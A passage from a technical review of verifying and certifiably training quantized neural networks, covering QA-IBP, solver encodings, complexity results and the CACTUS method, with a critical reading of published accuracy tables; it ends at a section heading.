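To measure the benefit of cutting, Lechner and colleagues compared the full verifier with a version that only computes the bounds once and searches for an attack once. They used two 8-bit networks trained with QA-IBP, one on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives the share of test images that each version left undecided.

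| Dataset and radius in pixel steps | Without cutting | With cutting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| MNIST, 4 | 3.51% | 3.47% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 3.96% | 3.93% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 | 19.23% | 18.51% |

Each test set has 10,000 images, so at radius 4 cutting settled 72 more images on Fashion-MNIST, out of 1,923, and four more on MNIST.

Cutting helps so little because the input has 784 pixels. At radius 4, most pixels have nine possible values. Cutting one pixel's interval reduces its radius from 4 to 2 or 1.5 but leaves the other 783 unchanged, so the sum of the radii, 3,136, falls by less than 0.1%. Halving every pixel's interval once would take 2^784 boxes. Cutting should work better for networks with only a few inputs.

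Lechner and colleagues conclude that most of their improvement over earlier work came from training. That seems right, although they reach this conclusion by elimination, since they did not run the verifier on an ordinarily trained network of the same design. Their CIFAR-10 experiments also support this conclusion. One network classified well, but QA-IBP training had failed to make its robustness provable, and its certified accuracy was 0% even at radius 1.

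### Turning the network into a logical formula

Before QA-IBP, researchers verified integer networks with satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which decide whether any values make a logical formula true. For example, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner used the SMT solver Boolector in 2020.

Henzinger and colleagues made the 2020 method faster by first computing intervals for all neurons, then using them to shorten the formula in two ways.

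Intervals can show that a neuron's value never passes one or both of its clipping limits. If a four-bit neuron's value before clipping lies in [9, 14], the formula can omit both limits. If it lies in [7, 17], the formula needs only the upper limit of 15. Each omitted limit removes one case distinction for the solver. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) applies a related idea to one-bit networks and identifies neurons whose output is the same for every allowed input.

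Intervals also show how many bits a sum needs. The general rule reserves 23 bits for a sum of 784 products of 6-bit numbers, but seven are enough if the sum's interval is −1 to 49.

Another change reuses multiplications and doesn't need intervals. If a neuron's output x goes to two neurons with weights 3 and 6, the formula computes 3x once and shifts its bits one place to the left to get 6x.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the result on 6-bit networks with 52,650 parameters, which were trained with quantization-aware training but not certified training. The table shows the share of images for which the solver found a proof or an attack. The column for the earlier encoding uses the faster of the two underlying solvers they tried.

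| Radius in pixel steps | MNIST, earlier encoding | MNIST, improved | Fashion-MNIST, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% | 40.9% |

The median time on MNIST fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, and the mean from 3,931 to 90, counting only the images each method solved. The real improvement is larger, because the new figures include harder images on which the earlier encoding timed out.

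Most of the improvement came from the intervals. With all the optimizations, the solver settled 318 MNIST images. It settled 107 without the interval analysis and 88 without the simplified clipping. Leaving out the shorter bit strings or the reused multiplications lowered the count by only two or three. So a solver also depends heavily on good interval bounds, and networks trained with QA-IBP might suit it well, though neither team tested that combination.

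Lechner and colleagues compare their 20-second limit with the mean of 90 seconds and note that their networks were larger. The convolutional layers of their MNIST network alone have about three million parameters. But the networks, training and hardware all differed, so the comparison doesn't show that splitting verifies a given network faster.

### Is an integer network harder to verify in principle?

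Henzinger and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason why verifiers for integer networks lag behind those for real-valued ones. They proved that verifying integer networks can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Verifying real-valued ReLU networks is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe the inputs and outputs in question. This places it among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than NP.

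The proof needs very wide integers. The problem's input includes the number of bits, written in binary, so about twenty digits are enough to specify a neuron with a million bits. One such neuron can store an entire truth table. The proof also needs a specification language that can compare all these bits at once.

An 8-bit image classifier has no such neurons, and its robustness condition is much simpler, requiring only that no rival class wins when each pixel stays within its limits. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledged that their language is more expressive than most practical properties require.

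*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) identifies which assumptions cause the extra hardness. It proves that finding a violation in an already quantized network is NP-complete with either kind of specification. The problem is in NP because a proposed attack can be checked by running the network on it once.

To show that the problem is also NP-hard, they build logic out of neurons. For inputs that are 0 or 1, the expression

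ReLU(a + b + c) − ReLU(a + b + c − 1)

equals 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Another neuron can check that n such conditions all hold, by adding them up and subtracting n − 1. Finding an input that makes the output 1 then solves 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying many "or" conditions together. The weights are so simple that quantization does not disturb the construction.

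Alsmann and colleagues classify fixed-point verification as PSPACE-complete only when the specification works on bits and the number format is part of the input. They therefore attribute the higher complexity to the specification language and not to quantization.

This weakens the theoretical explanation for slow verifiers, but a practical one remains, since two NP-complete problems can take very different amounts of time at the sizes people care about. In a real-valued network, ReLU consists of two straight pieces, which linear programming handles well. The rounded version is a staircase with up to 2^N levels, and Henzinger and colleagues point out that this makes the same techniques extremely inefficient.

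### Integer programming for PyTorch networks

The encodings above assume a simplified fixed-point format. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead models the scheme that PyTorch uses, which has real-valued scales and zero-points. Its verifier, EQV, encodes the network as linear inequalities over integer variables and uses an integer programming solver to search for an attack.

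Rounding takes two inequalities. If s is the value before rounding and r is the integer after it, then

r ≤ s + 0.5 and r ≥ s − 0.5 + δ

where δ is a tiny positive constant. For s = 12.3, r must lie between about 11.8 and 12.8, which leaves only 12. An exact half goes up, so the proof assumes a device that does the same. For clipping, the encoding adds variables that can be only 0 or 1 and that select whether a value or its limit applies.

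EQV first searches for an attack by gradient descent and then computes bounds for every neuron. If neither step determines whether the network is robust, EQV uses the bounds to simplify the integer program and then calls the solver.

Huang and colleagues tested 100 MNIST images per network, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. On a small convolutional network at radius 4, the solver alone timed out on 94 images. With bounds, it finished all 100 in a total of 222 seconds. At large radii, the bounds become too loose to help, and the attack search matters more. On a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons at radius 16, the solver timed out on all 100 images with or without bounds, but adding the search reduced the number of timeouts to 78.

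They also report much faster times than *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier verifier based on integer programming. The comparison is only approximate because QVIP does not support PyTorch's scheme, so the two tools ran on networks with different weights.

EQV had 30 minutes per image to verify two ordinarily trained networks. Each cell below shows the shares of images it proved robust, showed to be vulnerable and left undecided. Some cells add up to less than 100%, presumably because the network misclassified the remaining images.

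| Radius in input steps | One hidden layer of 100 neurons | Two hidden layers of 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% / 2% / 0% | 88% / 1% / 11% |
| 8 | 89% / 9% / 0% | 16% / 2% / 82% |
| 12 | 62% / 28% / 8% | 1% / 7% / 92% |
| 16 | 33% / 57% / 8% | 0% / 22% / 78% |

The larger network has about 670,000 parameters. EQV settles most images at radius 4 but leaves most undecided at radius 8. Running 20 threads in parallel improved efficiency by less than 10%.

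At radius 4, the QA-IBP verifier left only 3.47% of MNIST images undecided after 20 seconds, on a network several times larger. The ablation suggests that training probably accounts for much of that difference. But in the first column, a small, ordinarily trained network was provably robust on 96 of 100 images at radius 4, about the same as the 95.6% certified accuracy that Lechner and colleagues report for their MNIST network. If the two radii are in comparable units, an exact solver doesn't need certified training when the dataset is easy and the network and radius are small.

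Some newer verifiers handle more neurons but solve a different problem. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider attackers who change the stored weights instead of the image. For example, flipping the top bit of the 8-bit weight 85 turns it into −43. Their tool replaces an attacked weight with an interval, computes bounds, and passes unresolved cases to a solver. They tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and weights of four to eight bits. But these networks convert the weights back to real numbers and run in floating point, so the solver doesn't have to model rounding and saturation at every neuron. The results therefore don't show that exact verification now works for integer networks of 5,120 neurons.

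## What do interval-trained integer networks cost in accuracy and computing time?

In 2022, Lechner and colleagues tested QA-IBP on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. It certified nearly all of MNIST and more than half of Fashion-MNIST at the largest radius they tried. On CIFAR-10 it produced weak classifiers or a good classifier with no certificates.

### Results on greyscale images

The MNIST network has five convolutional layers with 64 to 512 filters, and the Fashion-MNIST network has three with 64 to 128. Both end with two fully connected layers. All weights and activations have eight bits, even in the first and last layers, which some quantization-aware methods leave in floating point because rounding them lowers accuracy considerably.

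After training, the team ran their verifier on each test image for at most 20 seconds. They compared the results with figures for two earlier solver-based methods.

| Method | MNIST, standard | MNIST, radius 1 | MNIST, radius 4 | Fashion-MNIST, standard | Fashion-MNIST, radius 1 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, 2020 encoding | 97.1% | 92% | 0% | 85.6% | 44% | 0% |
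| Solver, improved encoding | 97.1% | 99% | 53% | 85.6% | 76% | 36% |
| QA-IBP | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

Training explains only part of the improvement. The solver figures are for the much smaller 6-bit network of Henzinger and colleagues, which had no certified training. They were also measured on samples of only 50 or 100 images per radius. With 100 images, a figure of 53% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Sampling is also why the solver could certify 99% of images on a network with 97.1% standard accuracy.

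The solver figures may not be certified accuracies. Henzinger and colleagues published the number of images that the solver settled, either by proving robustness or by finding an attack. With the improved encoding, it settled 99 MNIST images at radius 1 and 54 at radius 4, and 76 and 18 Fashion-MNIST images at the same radii. Dividing these counts by the sample sizes gives the percentages in the table almost exactly, with a difference of one image on MNIST at radius 4. So either the solver found hardly any attacks, or the table counts some attacks as certificates. In either case, the low figures at radius 4 mostly reflect timeouts, and many of the unsettled images may be robust.

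The QA-IBP results show the most that a better verifier could add. At radius 4 on Fashion-MNIST, the network correctly classified 26.5% of the test images without the verifier being able to certify them. The verifier left 18.5% of the test images undecided, so it must have found attacks on at least another 8%. A perfect verifier could therefore certify no more than 78.3%. On MNIST, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 99.1%, because almost all the correctly classified images without certificates could be undecided cases.

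The table doesn't show how much interval training lowered standard accuracy on these datasets, because the team reports no results for the same 8-bit networks trained without intervals.

### How large is a radius of 4?

Both papers define the inputs as integers, so a radius of 1 is one integer step, but neither specifies how pixel values become integers. If the 8-bit network receives the original pixel values from 0 to 255, one step is 1/255 of the pixel range, and a radius of 4 is about 1.6% of it.

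The radius is much more likely to be measured in units of 1/255 than in steps of the activation format. If the program rescaled pixels to run from 0 to 1 and then stored them in that format, which has steps of 1/16 on CIFAR-10, a radius of 4 would be a quarter of the pixel range. QA-IBP would then have certified 22.4% of the images at about eight times the radius at which the best floating-point network in Mao and colleagues' comparison reached 35.41%, which is hard to believe.

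The unit of the 6-bit network's radius is similarly uncertain. If the network rounded its inputs to six bits, each step would cover about four pixel levels, and its radius of 1 would be as large as QA-IBP's radius of 4. But Henzinger and colleagues built on the 2020 encoding, which kept pixels at eight bits, and Lechner and colleagues chose their radii to match, so the two papers probably use the same unit.

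A radius of 4/255 is far below the 0.1 and 0.3 usually used for floating-point networks on MNIST. The 95.6% result therefore shows that interval training works with integer arithmetic, but it is not evidence that integer networks match floating-point ones on MNIST.

### Where training fails

For CIFAR-10, Lechner and colleagues used the same design as for Fashion-MNIST and varied the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

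| Weight decay | Standard accuracy | Certified, radius 1 | Certified, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. The first network is a poor classifier, but three quarters of the images it classifies correctly are certified at radius 4. The second classifies more images correctly, and about half of its correct classifications are certified. The third has respectable accuracy for a small classifier, but the bounds don't prove any image robust.

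Lechner and colleagues present the table as an example of the known trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but only the first two rows fit that description. By their own diagnosis, the third row is a failed training run. They found that the bounds of many internal neurons had reached the smallest and largest values of the 8-bit format, while their ordinary activations had not. As in the one-neuron example earlier, the bounds then pass no gradient, so training can't improve them.

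A rough calculation with the published layer sizes shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the average weight is 0.05 in absolute value, which is about three steps on the network's weight grid, and ignore the narrowing effect of ReLU. The radius of each neuron's interval then grows as follows:

| Layer | Inputs per neuron | Growth factor | Radius after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | – | – | 0.016 |
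| First convolution | 75 | 3.75 | 0.059 |
| Second convolution | 576 | 28.8 | 1.7 |
| Third convolution | 864 | 43.2 | 73 |

Activations in this network can only represent values from 0 to about 16. If a neuron in the third layer has an ordinary activation of 5, its bounds are −68 and 78 before clipping, and 0 and 16 afterwards. The interval grows much more than the activation because its radius depends on the absolute values of the weights, so positive and negative weights can't partly cancel as they do in the activation.

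A floating-point network would have the same wide interval, but its ReLU has no upper limit. It would set the lower bound to 0 and leave the upper bound at 78 with its gradient intact, so training could still reduce the upper bound. This is why Lechner and colleagues consider the failure specific to quantized networks.

Weight decay counteracts saturation because smaller weights give narrower intervals, and it acts even on weights that receive no gradient. However, the weight grid is so coarse that keeping the weights small means setting many of them to zero. The second layer avoids widening the intervals only if the absolute values of each neuron's 576 weights add up to at most 1. Since the smallest nonzero weight is 1/64, at most 64 of them can be nonzero. Some widening is acceptable, but a network with narrow intervals still loses many of its connections, which may be one reason strong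 weight decay lowers accuracy so much.

The QA-IBP loss depends only on the bounds, so the third network presumably learned to classify well during pre-training and early interval training, before the bounds widened. The team's larger networks also reached high accuracy without certificates on all three datasets. This fits the calculation above, since layers with more inputs per neuron tend to widen the intervals faster.

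### How much of the loss comes from quantization?

Certified training lowers accuracy even in floating point, as Mao and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10. Only accuracy lost beyond that floating-point loss could be due to quantization.

The two sets of experiments use different radii, but their results can still be compared because a network that is robust within one radius is also robust within any smaller one. The floating-point network with 64.41% certified accuracy at 2/255 therefore has at least that much at 1/255, where the best QA-IBP network reached 34.1%, at least 30 points less. Similarly, the floating-point network with 35.41% at 8/255 has at least that much at 4/255, where QA-IBP reached 22.4%, at least 13 points less. Tuning on test images probably inflates the floating-point figures, but is unlikely to account for gaps this large.

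By 2021, plain interval training of floating-point networks had already reached 34.97% certified accuracy at 8/255, so newer training methods are not the main reason for the gap at this larger radius either. That training used batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, in every layer. It also penalized unstable bounds while the radius grew. The published descriptions of the QA-IBP networks list no batch normalization layers, and the QA-IBP loss has no such penalty. Some of the gap could therefore come from network design and the training schedule.

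Separating these causes would require a floating-point network with the QA-IBP design, trained on intervals with the same schedule, which Lechner and colleagues do not report. Still, one run reached 83.1% standard accuracy, so an 8-bit network of this design can classify CIFAR-10 fairly well. The difficulty seems to come more from training on bounds that saturate than from rounding.

Methods for floating-point networks have moved away from minimizing the interval bound alone. SABR first searches for an adversarial image, then propagates a small box around it instead of the full box. MTL-IBP combines the loss on an adversarial image with the interval loss. These losses are not upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a separate verifier must certify the network after training.

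A recent method of this type is AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train with the help of a second network. This teacher has the same architecture and has learned from adversarial images, so it resists attacks well but is hard to verify. The loss for the network to be certified, the student, is

L = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on x_adv) + α · L_IBP

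The first term measures how far the student's class probabilities on an attacked image x_adv differ from the teacher's on the original image x. The second is the usual interval loss, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two terms. At α = 1 only the interval loss remains, which is the kind of objective QA-IBP uses. Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy so far on several benchmarks. In a common setup, copying the teacher's output scores gave up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than copying its internal features.

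They also point out that training on tighter bounds, such as those that bound each neuron's output with sloping lines, consistently gives worse results than training on intervals. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to minimize. So tighter bounds would not obviously improve QA-IBP, even if someone adapted them to integer arithmetic.

Kaulen and colleagues tuned plain IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP for floating-point networks on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 and found that all three reached very similar combinations of standard and certified accuracy. They suspect that interval-based training has reached its limit on this benchmark. By choosing better settings, they could also often markedly improve standard accuracy over earlier publications while keeping certified accuracy about the same. QA-IBP has been tuned far less, with three values of one setting tried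 on CIFAR-10, so its published results probably understate what it can do.

Larger image collections remain difficult for every method. In 2021, a floating-point network trained with plain interval training could be certified on 17.64% of images at 1/255 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. Lechner and colleagues did not test their method on any dataset harder than CIFAR-10.

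### Computing time

Lechner and colleagues trained each network on a single GPU. Their 5 million steps of 512 images equal about 42,700 passes over MNIST's 60,000 training images. Pre-training adds 43 passes. By comparison, the floating-point result of 34.97% on CIFAR-10 took 160 passes, and the TinyImageNet result took 80.

Unless the step count is a misprint, QA-IBP training was therefore more than 250 times as long. The paper doesn't explain why, and the integer grid alone doesn't seem to require so many steps. At the stated learning rate, a weight that always moved in the same direction would cross its whole 8-bit range in about 40,000 steps. A much shorter schedule might work as well, but the paper reports no experiment with one.

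They don't report training time in hours either, but one can estimate it for the MNIST network by counting multiplications and additions. Each layer needs two products, one for the centres of the intervals and one for the radii, and the gradients take twice as much work again. On a GPU that sustains ten trillion operations per second, training would take between two and twelve days. The range is wide because the layer list doesn't specify whether the convolutions pad the edges of the image, which changes the size of every later layer.

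Verification is fast when the bounds succeed immediately. Undecided images take longer because each runs for the full 20 seconds. At radius 4, this adds up to about two hours for MNIST and ten for Fashion-MNIST if the images run one after another. Cutting boxes settled few additional images, so most of this time produced no result.

The deployed network runs as fast as any other 8-bit network of its design because it has the same layers and arithmetic. Computing a certificate for a new image at run time would take roughly two additional passes through the network.

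### Proposed remedies for saturation

Lechner and colleagues suggest adapting the integer format's range to the bounds. Existing methods adapt it to the ordinary activations. For example, Jacob and colleagues track a moving average of the values that occur during training, and the PACT method learns the upper limit by gradient descent. Neither method keeps the bounds within the range when the bounds are much wider than the activations.

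Adapting the range to the bounds makes the steps coarser, because eight bits allow only 256 levels. In the calculation above, a range that reached 78 would need steps of about 0.3, nearly five times as coarse as the current 1/16. Activations near 5 would then be only about 16 steps above zero. The team also suggests giving the affected layers more bits. Three more bits would extend the range from 16 to 128 without making the steps coarser, but such a layer would no longer fit 8-bit hardware.

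They also propose changing the weight decay during training to suit both the bounds and the ordinary activations, searching automatically for better architectures, and adopting newer methods for floating-point networks, such as SABR. SABR addresses the saturation directly by using smaller boxes. With a box one tenth as wide, the third-layer radius in the example would be 7.3 instead of 73, and the neuron's bounds would be −2.3 and 12.3. The upper bound would then lie within the range and pass a gradient again.

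But this would move part of the problem to verification, because the final proof has to cover the full radius, where the bounds could still saturate. Floating-point networks trained on small boxes rely on verifiers with tighter bounds than intervals, but Lechner and colleagues consider such verifiers less suitable for integer networks. Their alternative, cutting boxes into smaller ones, hardly helped on images.

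In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) re-run QA-IBP on another architecture and also use the SABR loss to train networks for later quantization. They imitate rounding by perturbing floating-point weights, so the limits of an integer format never clip the bounds during training. Their method therefore avoids the saturation problem, and their results don't show whether smaller boxes would solve it.

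## Can one network be trained to stay certified under many roundings?

QA-IBP fixes the number format before training starts, so a developer who later wants to run the network at a different precision, or on a chip with a different grid, has to train and certify a new one. Xu and Singh wanted to train a network once and compress it afterwards to suit each device. Their method, CACTUS (Compression Aware Certified Training Using network Sets), covers both quantization and pruning, which removes some of the weights.

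### A loss over several versions of the network

Ideally, training would find the best compressed network at every level of compression and minimize the worst-case loss of each. That search is far too large, since a network with n weights has 2^n rounded versions if each weight can go up or down. CACTUS instead takes a small set of versions, including the original network, and minimizes the average over the set of

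λ · L_std + (1 − λ) · L_cert

Here L_std is cross-entropy on the unperturbed image, L_cert is a loss for robustness, and λ sets their relative weight.

For L_cert, Xu and Singh use the SABR loss:

L_SABR = max over x′ within ε − τ of x of L_IBP(x′, τ)

L_IBP(x′, τ) = ln(1 + sum over every rival class i of exp(upper_i − lower_c))

The bounds come from a box of radius τ around x′, and c is the correct class. If ε is 8/255 and τ is a tenth of that, SABR searches for a damaging image x′ at most 7.2/255 away from x and propagates a box of radius 0.8/255 around it, so the box stays inside the allowed region. The small box keeps the intervals narrow but can miss the most damaging image.

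For pruning, CACTUS trains on the full network and one pruned copy, and picks a new pruning level at random for each batch of images. The pruned copy shares its remaining weights with the full network, so gradients pass straight back. Using more pruned copies per batch hardly helped. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 70% of the weights removed, certified accuracy was 32.46% with one random copy per batch and 33.21% with three. Results varied by about one point between training runs, so the difference may be noise. Training with five pruned copies took 1,124 minutes instead of 416.

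### Weight changes in place of rounding

Rounding is harder to include because it blocks gradients. CACTUS leaves it out of training and uses adversarial weight perturbation instead. Rounding a weight to the nearest multiple of a step size q moves it by at most q/2. In each training step, CACTUS uses gradients to look for the weight changes Δ, none larger than a limit η, that increase the loss most. It then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss at θ + Δ.

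Xu and Singh justify this with a theorem. Write loss(θ) for L_std + L_cert with weights θ, Δ* for the worst possible change, and Q(θ) for the rounded weights. If q ≤ 2η, then

loss(θ + Δ*) ≥ loss(Q(θ))

Rounding moves each weight by no more than q/2, which is at most η, so the rounded network is one of the candidates in the search. The maximum loss over all candidates is therefore at least as high as the rounded network's loss.

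The condition q ≤ 2η comes from the appendix. The main text requires the stricter q ≤ η. The proof works under the looser condition, so both versions of the theorem are true.

With an exact search and the plain interval loss over the full radius, this argument would yield certificates for many roundings at once. If the total loss at θ + Δ* were below ln 2, about 0.69, the sum of exponentials inside L_IBP would be below 1. Every rival's upper bound would then be below the correct class's lower bound for all weights within η of the originals, so the image would be provably robust under every rounding with a step of up to 2η.

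CACTUS does not achieve this, because its gradient search may miss the most harmful change and so gives only a lower bound on the maximum. If the true maximum is 2.0 and the search finds 1.4, a rounded network could have a loss of 1.8, which would violate the theorem's inequality for the 1.4 used in training. The SABR loss is also limited, because even its exact maximum would not cover images outside the small boxes.

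The theorem also covers only the weights. An integer network rounds its activations at every layer and clips those that are too large, and there may be no weight change within η that has the same effect. Weights outside the grid's range are another exception, because clipping can move them by more than q/2.

CACTUS training is meant to produce a network that still passes verification after rounding, but the training alone does not certify the network. Someone has to run the verifier again for each number format.

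### Results at eight bits

Xu and Singh trained a network of five convolutional and two fully connected layers, with batch normalization after every layer but the last. They compared CACTUS with SABR, which does not prepare the network for quantization, and with their own reproduction of QA-IBP on the same architecture. The table gives standard and certified accuracy in percent. Radii are fractions of the pixel range, and int8 means 8-bit integers.

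| Dataset and radius | SABR, unquantized | SABR, int8 | QA-IBP, int8 | CACTUS, unquantized | CACTUS, int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.23 / 98.22 | 93.45 / 56.14 | 99.12 / 95.21 | 99.15 / 98.16 | 98.45 / 95.62 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.75 / 93.40 | 88.25 / 15.23 | 95.67 / 91.24 | 98.14 / 92.89 | 96.07 / 92.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 / 62.83 | 68.28 / 17.86 | 64.47 / 56.90 | 75.78 / 60.73 | 71.24 / 58.33 |
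| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 42.18 / 1.12 | 32.57 / 20.75 | 51.27 / 32.65 | 49.38 / 28.81 |

On CIFAR-10, the int8 CACTUS network has 4.5 points less certified accuracy than unquantized SABR at 2/255 and 6.3 points less at 8/255. Its lead over QA-IBP in certified accuracy is 1.4 points at 2/255 and 8.1 points at 8/255. On MNIST, that lead is less than one point. CACTUS also has much higher standard accuracy than QA-IBP on CIFAR-10. Xu and Singh report gains at 8/255 of 7.2 points in standard accuracy and 8.06 points in certified accuracy, but the first is measured against SABR and the second against QA-IBP. The gain in standard accuracy over QA-IBP is 16.8 points.

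The same CACTUS weights also reached 58.27% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 31.89% at 8/255 in 16-bit floating point (fp16). One network therefore worked at several precisions without retraining, but this result covers only two roundings. Xu and Singh report no results below eight bits, where the grid is coarser and preparing the network for rounding should matter most.

Training for pruning and quantization together lowered certified accuracy a little more. At 8/255, a network trained this way had 27.51% certified accuracy at int8 and 31.20% with 70% of its weights removed.

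CACTUS gave smaller gains on ResNet-18, a deeper standard architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the int8 version of the CACTUS network reached 62.34% standard and 44.78% certified accuracy, compared with 58.67% and 41.23% for SABR. On TinyImageNet at 4/255, it reached 30.78% and 17.34%, compared with 29.34% and 16.45%.

CACTUS adds a modest amount of training time. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training on one A100 GPU took 296 minutes with SABR, 312 with QA-IBP and 365 with CACTUS for quantization.

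### QA-IBP did much better the second time

The reproduction of QA-IBP used to test CACTUS also certified much more of CIFAR-10 than the original experiments did. Lechner and colleagues had certified at most 34.1% at a radius of one pixel step and 22.4% at four. The reproduced network reached 56.90% at 2/255, which implies at least as much at 1/255. It reached 20.75% at 8/255, probably twice the largest radius in the original experiments. On MNIST it reached 91.24% at 0.3, one of the usual radii for floating-point networks.

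Batch normalization is a plausible reason, since it keeps activations in a moderate range and the original networks apparently lacked it. Xu and Singh list a single weight decay, 0.00001, for all their networks. If they used it for QA-IBP too, the method worked with the same weight decay as the original CIFAR-10 run that ended with no certificates. Their training was also far shorter, at 100 passes over the data, so the millions of steps that Lechner and colleagues used were probably unnecessary.

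At 2/255, the reproduction has 71.25% standard accuracy without quantization and 64.47% at int8. This is unexpected because QA-IBP trains the rounded network, which should therefore perform best. Perhaps the unquantized figure comes from a separate network that Xu and Singh trained without rounding, or perhaps the int8 conversion at test time differed from the one used in training.

Mao and colleagues complain that comparisons in this field use systematically under-tuned settings. Xu and Singh call their QA-IBP run a "best-effort reproduction", so better tuning might narrow the remaining gap.

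### SABR loses too much, too early

The weakest part of the comparison is the SABR baseline. Its unquantized results are good and close to the best that Mao and colleagues obtained. The trouble starts at fp16:

| SABR on | Unquantized | fp16 | int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.23 / 98.22 | 96.14 / 81.12 | 93.45 / 56.14 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.75 / 93.40 | 96.24 / 74.28 | 88.25 / 15.23 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 / 62.83 | 67.18 / 31.25 | 68.28 / 17.86 |
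| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 45.35 / 12.11 | 42.18 / 1.12 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the network lost 12 points of standard accuracy at fp16, and it was slightly more accurate at int8. The fp16 loss is unexpected because rounding to fp16 changes weights so little that it should hardly affect a classifier. Except for extremely small numbers, it changes a value by at most one part in 2,048. It moves a weight of 0.1 by less than 0.00005, whereas an 8-bit grid from −1 to 1 can move it by 0.004, about 80 times as much.

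The verifier can't be the cause, because measuring standard accuracy doesn't require one. Something other than the rounding of weights must have gone wrong, perhaps in how the conversion treated the batch normalization layers. For comparison, the tiny MNIST classifier that Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner rounded without any preparation in 2020 lost 2.5 points of standard accuracy at eight bits and none at ten.

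Other results from the same paper support the same conclusion. On TinyImageNet with ResNet-18, SABR's certified accuracy fell only from 18.67% to 16.45% at int8. The paper gives no unquantized figure for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but certified accuracy fell by only four points between fp16 and int8, and the int8 network had more than twice the certified accuracy of the smaller network at the same radius. Xu and Singh got these results even though they used a weaker verifier for ResNet-18, because exact methods scale badly to networks of that size.

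A CACTUS network trained only for pruning, with no rounding or weight perturbation, had almost the same certified accuracy as SABR before quantization, 34.76% against 35.13% at 8/255. At int8 it kept 21.64%, while SABR kept 1.12%. Training with pruned weights may help a network tolerate rounded ones, but it is also possible that SABR's int8 figure is unreliable.

Xu and Singh cite *On the Feasibility of Compressing Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, by Vaishnavi, Krish and colleagues, as support for the claim that compression harms certified networks. But that paper compresses networks by knowledge distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, so its results can't be used to check the losses from rounding.

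The tables also show signs of copying errors. SABR's unpruned result on CIFAR-10 in one table is the same pair of figures that another table lists for 50% pruning, and the remaining SABR results are shifted in the same way. The pair 32.45% and 18.67% appears both for unpruned SABR on TinyImageNet and for SABR on CIFAR-10 with 90% of its weights removed. In the tests at high pruning levels, four of the six gains in certified accuracy are exactly 2.78 points.

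CACTUS's own int8 results look plausible, and none of this shows that the method fails. But QA-IBP is a more informative comparison than SABR. The gap of tens of points between CACTUS and SABR at int8 probably overstates how much an ordinary certified network loses when rounded carefully.

### How large is a weight change of 0.25?

Xu and Singh set η to 0.25 after trying four values on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

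| η | Unquantized | fp16 | int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.47 / 36.27 | 45.17 / 28.45 | 42.36 / 16.72 |
| 0.25 | 51.27 / 32.65 | 48.16 / 31.89 | 49.38 / 28.81 |
| 0.5 | 50.87 / 28.50 | 48.24 / 28.14 | 46.29 / 27.86 |
| 1 | 21.25 / 15.42 | 20.45 / 16.72 | 19.66 / 15.89 |

The pattern is what one would expect. A larger η lowers accuracy before quantization and makes the network less sensitive to it.

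However, η = 0.25 is puzzlingly large. Taken literally, it covers rounding steps of up to 0.5, and an 8-bit grid with steps of 0.5 would run from −64 to 63.5. Neural network weights are usually far smaller. In a layer with 576 inputs, like two of the layers in this network, PyTorch's default settings initialize every weight between about −0.042 and 0.042. A search that could change each of these weights by 0.25 could reverse all their signs, and no classifier would still work after that.

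So the search may have found changes far milder than the worst case, or η may have a different unit, such as a fraction of the typical weight. Batch normalization is another possible explanation. It cancels a layer's overall scale, so multiplying all the weights by ten barely changes the layer's output but makes a change of 0.25 matter a tenth as much. Training could therefore reduce the effect of such changes by growing the weights. This would not help against int8 rounding, whose steps grow with the weights.

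The first row is just as hard to reconcile with the theorem. Even η = 0.1 covers steps of up to 0.2, much coarser than an 8-bit grid needs for weights of ordinary size. If weight rounding were the only change and the search were nearly exact, quantization should not have raised the loss above its level in training. Yet certified accuracy fell from 36.27% to 16.72%. The theorem gives a reason to perturb the weights, but η is chosen by trial and error.

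### What did the verifier check?

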